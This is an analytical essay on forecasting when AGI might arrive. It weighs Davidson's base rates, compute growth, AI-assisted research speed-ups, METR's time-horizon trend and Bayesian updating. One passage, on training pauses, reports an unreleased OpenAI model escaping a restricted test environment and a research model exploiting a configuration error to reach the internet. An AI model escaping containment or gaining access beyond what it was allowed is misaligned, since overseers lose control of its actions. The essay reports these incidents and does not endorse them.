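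Several prominent critics think this limit, or one like it, will keep language models from becoming AGI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that people keep forming new concepts as they work on a problem, in a way that language models don't. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ too much from their training data, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that predicting text can lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

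LeCun's alternative is a kind of deep learning, so language models could stall without deep learning having failed. But a stall would still undermine the argument for measuring the distance to AGI, because we can't use language models' scores to estimate how far away their replacement is. Anyone who agrees with these critics is waiting for a new idea. Counting years of effort is a crude way to estimate when that idea will arrive, but it may be as good as any other.

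Developers are looking for ways around the limit. In long programming sessions, earlier models summarised their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search its earlier work. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out the rules of each game while playing, suggest that this kind of memory matters. It scored much higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

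Those games are short and have fixed rules, so they can't show whether notes would be enough for a year of office work. Notes can preserve a client's preferences or the reason a fix failed, but they may be much less useful for judgment that an experienced worker can't put into words. Companies can also retrain their models on records of past work, but they have to collect those records first, and language models usually need far more examples than people do.

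However, a system might not have to learn like a person to do a person's job. It could make up for slow learning by being fast and cheap, trying thousands of approaches where a human would try a few. This works best when a program can check which attempt succeeded, which again favours mathematics and code.

### Telling a general ability from many narrow skills

Both sides can explain why a model does well on most benchmarks. The model might have a general ability, or its developers might have trained it on material resembling each test. These explanations make different predictions that researchers could test.

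| Observation | If the ability is general | If there are many narrow skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one subject | Helps in most others | Helps in related ones and harms some others |
| First scores on a new kind of test | High for models that lead older tests | Low until developers train for it |
| Work that programs can't check | Keeps pace with mathematics and code | Falls further behind |
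| Months in the same job | Performance improves without retraining | Performance hardly changes |

The results of Cheng and colleagues fit the last column, at least for small models. So does the score of 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a new test given to models that had done well on older ones. But people who design benchmarks look for tasks that current models can't do, so low first scores are partly a result of how they choose the tasks. A fairer trial would use ordinary work, chosen without first checking whether the models could do it, and would include only models whose training ended before the tasks were published.

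The rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret, because six months is enough time for a company to train a model on thousands of similar games, and also enough for a better general model to appear. Testing on a new set of games with a different design would help tell which explains the improvement, especially if Astra played them before OpenAI could retrain it.

Even a collection of narrow skills could count as AGI under Davidson's definition if it was broad and cheap enough. AGI's arrival date would then depend on how many skills were still missing and how quickly developers could add them, and existing benchmarks don't measure either.

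## Do the money, the computing power and AI-run research change the odds?

Someone who distrusts every benchmark can still argue that Davidson's 8 percent is too low. His method depends on how much effort goes into building AI, and that effort has grown quickly. There may have been no real attempts in the early decades, and AI systems now do some of the research.

### Counting compute instead of years

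Davidson's exchange rate between research and compute makes one trial a rise of about 23 percent in the compute used for the largest training run. A round 20 percent is close enough. Epoch AI put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year in September 2025, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite four- to fivefold growth since 2010. At fivefold, the number of trials in a year is

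log(5) ÷ log(1.2) = 8.8,

compared with one if each calendar year is a trial.

The computing power used in the largest training run has grown by roughly twenty orders of magnitude since the 1950s. If each equal percentage increase counts as a trial, that is about 250 trials, none of which produced AGI. Ten more years at the present rate would add 88 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 88/637, or 14 percent, compared with 2.6 percent when trials are calendar years. The guess about early computers changes the result little, since 150 past failures would give 16 percent and 350 would give 12 percent.

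Compute is unlikely to grow this fast for ten years, because of the cost. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were getting 2.4 times more expensive each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Davidson's moderate case had them reaching that price in 2036. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, one run would cost $2.6 trillion by then, roughly what Italy produces in a year. If compute instead kept growing fivefold a year for five years, and then grew only because computation got cheaper while spending stayed flat, the ten years would contain 52 trials and the chance of AGI would be about 9 percent. This calculation uses Davidson's assumption about how fast prices fall.

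Davidson's mistake about spending has a limited effect on his estimate because his trials are percentage increases, so a tenfold rise in spending adds only about 13 trials. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion, his compute-based estimate rises from about 10 percent to about 13 percent.

The cost of a training run is different from the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies invest in data centres, because those buildings and chips last for years and also serve customers. But the cost of one run leaves out the experiments that come before it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

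They also collect growth rates for other inputs. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though some had moved from other AI jobs. Revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still fund most of the spending.

Counting compute also overstates the number of attempts if AGI needs a new idea. A company would not have made nine new attempts by training the same kind of model on five times as many chips, though the extra chips would still help researchers test ideas. Davidson put only 30 percent of his initial weight on compute trials in his central case, which seems fair given this doubt.

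### Did the early decades count?

Nobody could have trained a modern language model in 1970, however clever the design. Some people therefore think we can learn almost nothing from AI failures that came before computers approached the brain's capacity.

Estimates of that capacity vary widely. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, based one on the brain's synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier started from the retina. He thought a computer could do the retina's job with about a billion instructions a second, and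 he scaled that up to about 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

The fastest supercomputer passed 10^13 operations a second in 2002, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^17 in 2018. The table shows how the chance of AGI by 2036 changes with the starting date, if each calendar year counts as one trial and there is no AGI by the end of 2026.

| Counting starts in | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
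|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2002 | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 2008 | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 2018 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2026 (no failures counted) | 9.2% | 3.2% |

A ten-thousandfold disagreement about the brain changes the answer by at most one percentage point. Even a forecaster who ignores every past failure can't get above 9.2 percent, because a late start only restores the starting odds. A late start has a larger effect when combined with growing effort. In Davidson's original figures, which assumed no AGI by the end of 2020, moving the start to 2000 raised his high estimate from 15 to 25 percent for researcher trials and from 22 to 28 percent for compute trials.

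The table may understate the argument, though. Some of the fields behind Davidson's first-trial probability also spent decades without the tools they needed. Powered flight took 104 years from Cayley's proposal of 1799, but only nine from 1894, when Maxim's engines lifted his machine off its rails. If we leave out the years before AI researchers had adequate computers, we should also leave out the years before aviators had adequate engines. The other fields would then look faster, and AGI's first-trial probability would rise. A forecaster would have to adjust all of Davidson's examples this way to find out by how much.

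Powerful hardware alone hasn't produced AGI so far. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, researchers have had a computer as powerful as a brain since 2008. One of Davidson's biological models gave AGI an even chance by the time training runs reached 10^24 operations. Training runs have passed that point without producing AGI, which counts against the model. Researchers also made useful progress on weak machines, developing the main method for training neural networks before 2000.

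### AI systems that do AI research

Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument over exceptions left one promising candidate, the possibility that machines will take over AI research before AGI exists. There is now some evidence about this, mostly from the AI companies themselves.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that an AI system "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't check.

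These shares of the work don't measure how much faster research goes. If they represent working time, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Anthropic has run into it because people now have more code than they can review. A later Anthropic study, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), found that its agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

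In September Anthropic assessed its own progress and found no sustained twofold acceleration. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR, which worked with the company from August to the end of October, later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. After allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and very little to faster growth in compute.

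This is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The test scores behind the estimate cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Still, METR's figure is far more believable than what staff report. In informal polls that October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

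If the whole field worked twice as fast for the next ten years, it would do 20 ordinary years of research, and Davidson's formula would give 5.1 percent instead of 2.6. The speed-up would have to keep growing to change the odds much more than that.

### When would the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Algorithms get harder to improve as the easy gains run out. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled annually. On those figures, every 1 percent gain in efficiency requires about 1 percent more effort to keep the same pace.

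They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient, so one point takes an efficiency gain of roughly 15 percent. If a model one point better makes research more than 15 percent more productive, each further point will arrive sooner than the one before it.

To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a recent Claude model had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

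The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. Using ten lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent would exceed. But METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only 4 percent per point, too little under either assumption. In a research note for METR (2026), two members of the Cunningham team call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

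METR's 1.9 doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In that model, self-amplification can also end as research gets harder. Some improvements have a ceiling. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, because the agents have so far mostly found the easy improvements.

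An acceleration might also fail to produce the abilities still needed for AGI. AI might get much better at improving things a program can check, such as the speed of code, without learning to do a job that takes months of experience. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration of this kind more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they add that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could help with almost everything.

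### Apollo, cancer and the Fifth Generation

Government funding can sometimes produce a technology quickly, as it did in the Manhattan Project, but decades of funding have not yet produced practical fusion power. Three other programmes help explain the difference.

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing, and NASA achieved it in July 1969. The agency's spending peaked at more than 4 percent of the federal budget. The engineering was extremely hard, but the engineers knew how far away the Moon was and how fast a rocket had to go to reach it, so they could turn money into measurable progress towards a fixed target.

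Ten years after Kennedy's speech, President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, and some of its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. Researchers had no measure of the problem comparable to the distance to the Moon, and cancer turned out to be many diseases with different causes. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

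Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest to AGI in its aims. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason, converse and translate. The ministry spent several hundred million dollars, mostly on logic programming and on special parallel machines to run it. The machines worked, but few customers bought them, and ordinary computers soon caught up. More money would probably not have helped, because the ministry had chosen the wrong method.

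Like NASA, AI companies can buy measurable progress, since more compute reliably lowers a model's prediction error. Like the cancer researchers, they don't know how much progress AGI will take, and it may require many separate skills. Like the Japanese ministry, they have put most of their money into one approach. Unlike all three, they sell useful products along the way, which could keep the research going after a missed deadline. But as long as investors fund most of the research, the boom could still end if those investors lose confidence.

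Counting these programmes gives two successes in five, but five famous cases don't make a base rate.

### Chips, power and pauses

Training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. If their compute grew only as fast as the chip stock, 3.3-fold a year, there would be 6.5 trials a year instead of 8.8. New data centres also need electricity, and power plants and grid connections can take years to build. Local opposition has become another obstacle. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

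A shortage of chips might slow algorithms down too. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that most recent algorithmic progress has helped big models more than small ones. Better algorithms may therefore be of limited use until companies have the compute to exploit them. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so AI systems that produced ten times as many ideas could not test them ten times as fast without more chips.

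OpenAI has also stopped some training by choice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused part of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from a restricted test environment. OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, after fixing weaknesses that its own agents had found in its defences.

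At 8.8 trials a year, an eleven-day pause amounts to about a quarter of a trial. Longer pauses are possible. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, though President Trump rejected new rules. But even if every company stopped increasing its training compute for a year and then resumed increasing it at the old rate, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall only from 14 percent to about 13 percent.

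## How long should the present rate of progress be expected to last?

How long AI keeps improving at its present rate affects the odds much more than a one-year pause would. Forecasters can take an outside view of this question too, because many other trends have risen steeply and then slowed.

People who doubt that AGI is near often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. An epidemic follows this pattern because it runs out of people to infect. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander accepts that nothing can grow forever, but replies that no one can infer from this when growth will slow, and that forecasters have often expected a slowdown too early.

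### What the start of an S-curve reveals

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve. If a quantity x has a ceiling K and starts out growing at rate r, then

growth rate = r(1 − x/K).

When a quantity on a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 90 percent of what it was at the start. Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that this length initially doubled every four months. If the ceiling were 400 hours, the doubling time would have lengthened to about 4.4 months. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish that slight slowdown from growth without a ceiling.

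METR makes a similar point in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because it had seen no slowdown, and with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Alexander's examples

Alexander's first example, the airspeed record, did flatten. It rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, which he describes as the limit of the ramjet. But Lockheed's SR-71, which set the record in 1976, used turbojets that worked only partly as ramjets at high speed, and the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already flown twice as fast in 1967. This supports Alexander's other explanation, that nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. To predict the plateau, a forecaster would have needed to know about budgets as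 well as engines.

Alexander's other examples are slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early. He says the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters kept expecting additions of solar power to level off while they kept growing. (Alexander attributes the solar figures to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, a report by the International Energy Agency. The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on policy, so they are not quite failed forecasts.) Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data on AI and predicted that progress would flatten. According to Alexander, the next model released was already off their curve.

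These cases show that people can call a slowdown too early, but Alexander chose them because they were embarrassing, so they can't show how often people make this mistake. Other trends have flattened abruptly. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and almost stopped rising around 2005, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. The tests by Nagy and colleagues are better evidence for Alexander, since simple extrapolation did well in them, but the tests covered only costs.

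### How METR measures time horizons

The data that the Wharton team used come from a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

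chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, for example, the model would succeed on 80 percent of tasks that take a person 72 minutes and on 30 percent of those that take 48 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

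| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Above 16 hours |

The first four values are from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

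The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, and METR's older set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, and in February 2028 if it doubled every 196. At the same two rates, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in November 2027 or January 2030.

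### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a model's result on one or two of them can greatly change its time horizon. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that METR lists at eight hours or longer. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR (2026) found in March that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

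The same analysis showed how sensitive the highest values are. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut the horizon to nine hours, even though this credited the model with more successes than it had. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the slope of the fitted curve too gentle, which overstated success on long tasks.

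These errors hardly affect the long-run trend. The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or nearly eight doublings, and a twofold error in one model's horizon is only one doubling. In a METR note (2026), one of the main researchers on the original study wrote that he trusts the rate of improvement much more than any particular model's horizon. But a slowdown would appear first in the newest models, where the measurements are worst, so METR's chart probably couldn't show one that began a few months ago.

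METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the slowdown the Wharton team expected had not appeared by then, at least on tasks whose answers a program can check.

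### Which trend is it?

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

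The writer Ramez Naam thinks the headline trend is misleading even for AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses company data on the tasks that staff give to AI. Models had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment Naam made to allow for badly specified tasks. Estimates based on METR's method were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

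If both measures doubled at the same speed, real work would be only about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Slower growth is therefore the more serious part of Naam's objection, but it is also less certain. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. METR's tasks stay fixed, so they are better for measuring a trend, though they resemble a real job less closely.

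The horizon could also start to grow faster. An AGI that could do everything people can would have no task length beyond which it usually failed, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so on this argument growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project builds such an acceleration into its forecasts. METR notes that the project's date for an automated programmer can fall anywhere from 2028 to 2050 depending only on how much easier each doubling is assumed to be than the last. It adds that there is little data on which to base that assumption.

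### Lindy's law on two different objects

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who can't do that, he recommends Lindy's law, under which something of unknown lifespan has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In his example, visitors to a geyser can reasonably expect another eruption soon if they learn that the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago.

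If a trend has lasted N years, the law gives the chance that it lasts at least n more as

N ÷ (N + n).

Alexander dates the start of the era of scaling up language models to 2019, seven years before he wrote. That gives an even chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years and a 22 percent (2/9) chance that it ends within two years. Other starting points give very different answers.

| What has lasted | Since | Even chance of lasting another | Chance of lasting ten more years |
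|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of AGI | 1956 | 70 years | 88% |
| Progress in deep learning | 2012 | 14 years | 58% |
| Scaling of language models | 2019 | 7 years | 41% |
| Faster progress with reasoning models | 2024 | 2 years | 17% |

The first row suggests that AGI is distant, and the second suggests that rapid progress will continue into the 2040s. Both could be right, since AI could improve for another 14 years without reaching AGI. AGI could also arrive next year, after 70 years without it. The law doesn't specify which row to use.

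To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how much more progress AGI requires. If AGI is ten years away at the present rate, progress has to last another ten years, and the law applied to deep learning gives this a 58 percent chance. If AGI is 60 years away at that rate, the chance that progress lasts long enough is 14/74, or 19 percent. A forecaster who has no idea how far away AGI is can't convert the age of the trend into a date, and can use only the age of the absence.

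If METR's horizons keep doubling every four months for two more years, they will grow 64-fold, from a working week to more than a working year. After seven years, they would have grown about two-million-fold, to tens of thousands of years of work. If the horizon measured everything that AGI needs, two or three years of this growth would probably be enough, so it would hardly matter whether the trend lasted seven years or fourteen. The more important uncertainty is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to the rest of human work.

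### Objections to using the law on trends

The geyser argument works only if the visitor arrives at a random point in the cycle, but people don't choose trends to forecast at random. They start asking how long AI will keep improving when its progress has become spectacular, and some trends are most spectacular shortly before they slow. If AI is one of them, the law would overestimate how long its progress will last. The law also doesn't account for how long similar trends have lasted, just as it didn't account for other buildings in Davidson's example.

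The starting date is a bigger problem. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and he applies the law to the time since a trend last changed shape. By that standard, the current trend may be only two years old, because progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, and METR's doubling time is much shorter if the data begin that year. The law would then give an even chance of another change by about 2028, but it doesn't predict whether that change would be a slowdown or another acceleration.

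Alexander's strongest point is that someone who is sure progress will stop soon should either give a model of what will stop it or explain why ignorance favours an early end. This is fair, but anyone who is sure progress will continue has the same obligation. A 41 or 58 percent chance of ten more years of progress doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

A forecaster who knows what causes a trend can do without the law. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the paper found that horizons rise with training compute roughly as predicted. If that relationship holds for the leading systems, a forecaster should look at companies' plans for data centres, and the age of the trend adds little.

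### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027 on, because progress has depended on inputs that can't keep growing exponentially. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. On the best-known scaling curves, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so it takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million-fold increase, to halve the error. Companies have already managed one such increase, but Ord doubts they can manage two more.

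Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Ord argues are also inefficient. In 2026 he thought companies could still increase the compute they use for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched what they use for the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Customers pay for longer reasoning every time they use the model, whereas a company pays for training only once. Ord suspects that METR's horizons have risen partly because developers spend more on each attempt, a cost the horizons don't include.

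He guesses that the contribution from adding compute will fall to about half of what it has been since 2020, but he does not predict that progress will stop, and he allows that new methods may take over, as jet engines took over from propellers. Even if the horizon's entire growth rate halved, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, which is close to the average since 2019.

One reply is that progress would stay fast even if spending on AI stopped growing as a share of the economy. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.4 times as efficient, effective compute still grows tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace with less new hardware for experiments. In the compute-slowdown model, however, halving the growth of compute halves total progress, including the part that comes from better algorithms.

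The evidence from 2026 can't settle how long the present rate of progress will last, because Ord expected most of the slowdown later. METR looked for obstacles during its months at Anthropic and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), saw no serious limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the following twelve months. METR added that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Ord could accept METR's finding, because diminishing returns can slow progress without stopping it.

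### Waiting for a new paradigm

Even if language models keep improving, they may never become AGI without a new idea, as LeCun and Byrnes believe. Alexander took up this argument in a second essay in May 2026, asking how large the new idea would have to be and how often ideas of that size have come along.

The answer depends almost entirely on how large a change AGI needs. It may need one like the transformer or the reasoning model. AI has had those two since deep learning took over in 2012, or one every seven years. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/7), or 76 percent. If AGI instead needs a change as large as the move from handwritten rules to deep learning, which has happened once in 70 years, the chance is 1 − e^(−10/70), or 13 percent. Both figures are only illustrations, because the first is based on two cases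 and the second on one, and counting paradigms differently would change them.

People who agree on what is missing still disagree about how large a change is needed to add it. Byrnes thinks that developers can't turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning on the job, however they train it afterwards, and that they would need a different design from the start. One of Alexander's readers thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because companies replace their models every few months and have little reason to let an old one keep learning. If the reader is right, the change is small and companies could make it whenever it became profitable.

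Other critics object that nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. Past breakthroughs give an average rate for the field, but they can't show that the next one will be the one AGI needs, or that one will be enough. A breakthrough can also take years to develop. GPT-3, for example, came eight years after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. These are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but they are equally good reasons to doubt anyone who is sure that the missing idea is decades away.

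Alexander also argues that companies now put most of their effort into scaling because it works. If it stopped working, they would move many researchers and chips to searching for something new. A stall could therefore shorten the wait for the next paradigm if investors kept funding the work after results stopped improving, which they didn't do in the AI winters.

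## How should base rates be combined with evidence from present systems?

A forecaster who accepts Davidson's base rate and also sees AI improving quickly has to combine the two. Bayes' theorem does this most simply with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the forecast.

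### What it takes to reach 50 percent

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's formula, with calendar years as trials, gives odds of n/(69 + m) that it arrives within the next n years. With m = 300, the odds that it arrives by the end of 2036 are 10/369. To make those odds even, the evidence from present systems would have to be 36.9 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

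| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, from the base rate | Ratio to reach 10% | Ratio to reach 50% | Ratio to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 0.8 | 7 | 64 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 1.9 | 17 | 152 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 4.1 | 37 | 332 |

Anyone who raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6 to 50 percent because of today's AI must think such AI was about 37 times as likely to exist if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. This is a strong claim because no probability can exceed 100 percent, so they must also think that AI like today's had at most a 1 in 37 chance of existing if AGI isn't coming by 2036.

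That is hard to believe, partly because the worlds without AGI by 2036 include some where it arrives in 2037 or 2045, and present AI would probably look much the same in those. Suppose someone proved that AGI will arrive by 2050 but learned nothing about the year. The chance of AGI by 2036 would rise to only 43 percent with m at 300, and to 49 percent with m at 2. So evidence that deep learning leads to AGI isn't enough to make AGI by 2036 more likely than not. The forecaster also needs evidence about how much progress is still needed and how fast it will come.

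### Estimating the ratio

A forecaster can compare predictions made before a result was known by people who expected AGI soon with those made by people who didn't. This comparison replaces a direct count of how often AI looks like this in worlds where AGI is near and in worlds where it isn't, which is impossible because we can observe only one world.

A result that surprises everyone may hardly favour either side, as an example from mathematics shows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. How strongly this supports AGI arriving soon depends on how much more likely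 the result seemed to people who expected AGI soon than to people who didn't. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. If people who expected AGI much later had given it 1 percent, the ratio between the two forecasts would be 7. If they had given it 5 percent, the ratio would be 1.4.

The AI Futures Project updated its forecast more directly in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that the use of AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Their model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February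 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The median date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

This method spares the forecaster from guessing a ratio, but it depends on the model. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. A surprise that large may mean the model's structure is wrong, in which case the surviving simulations are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, so someone who thought 1.7 very unlikely beforehand should suspect that the true figure is somewhat lower.

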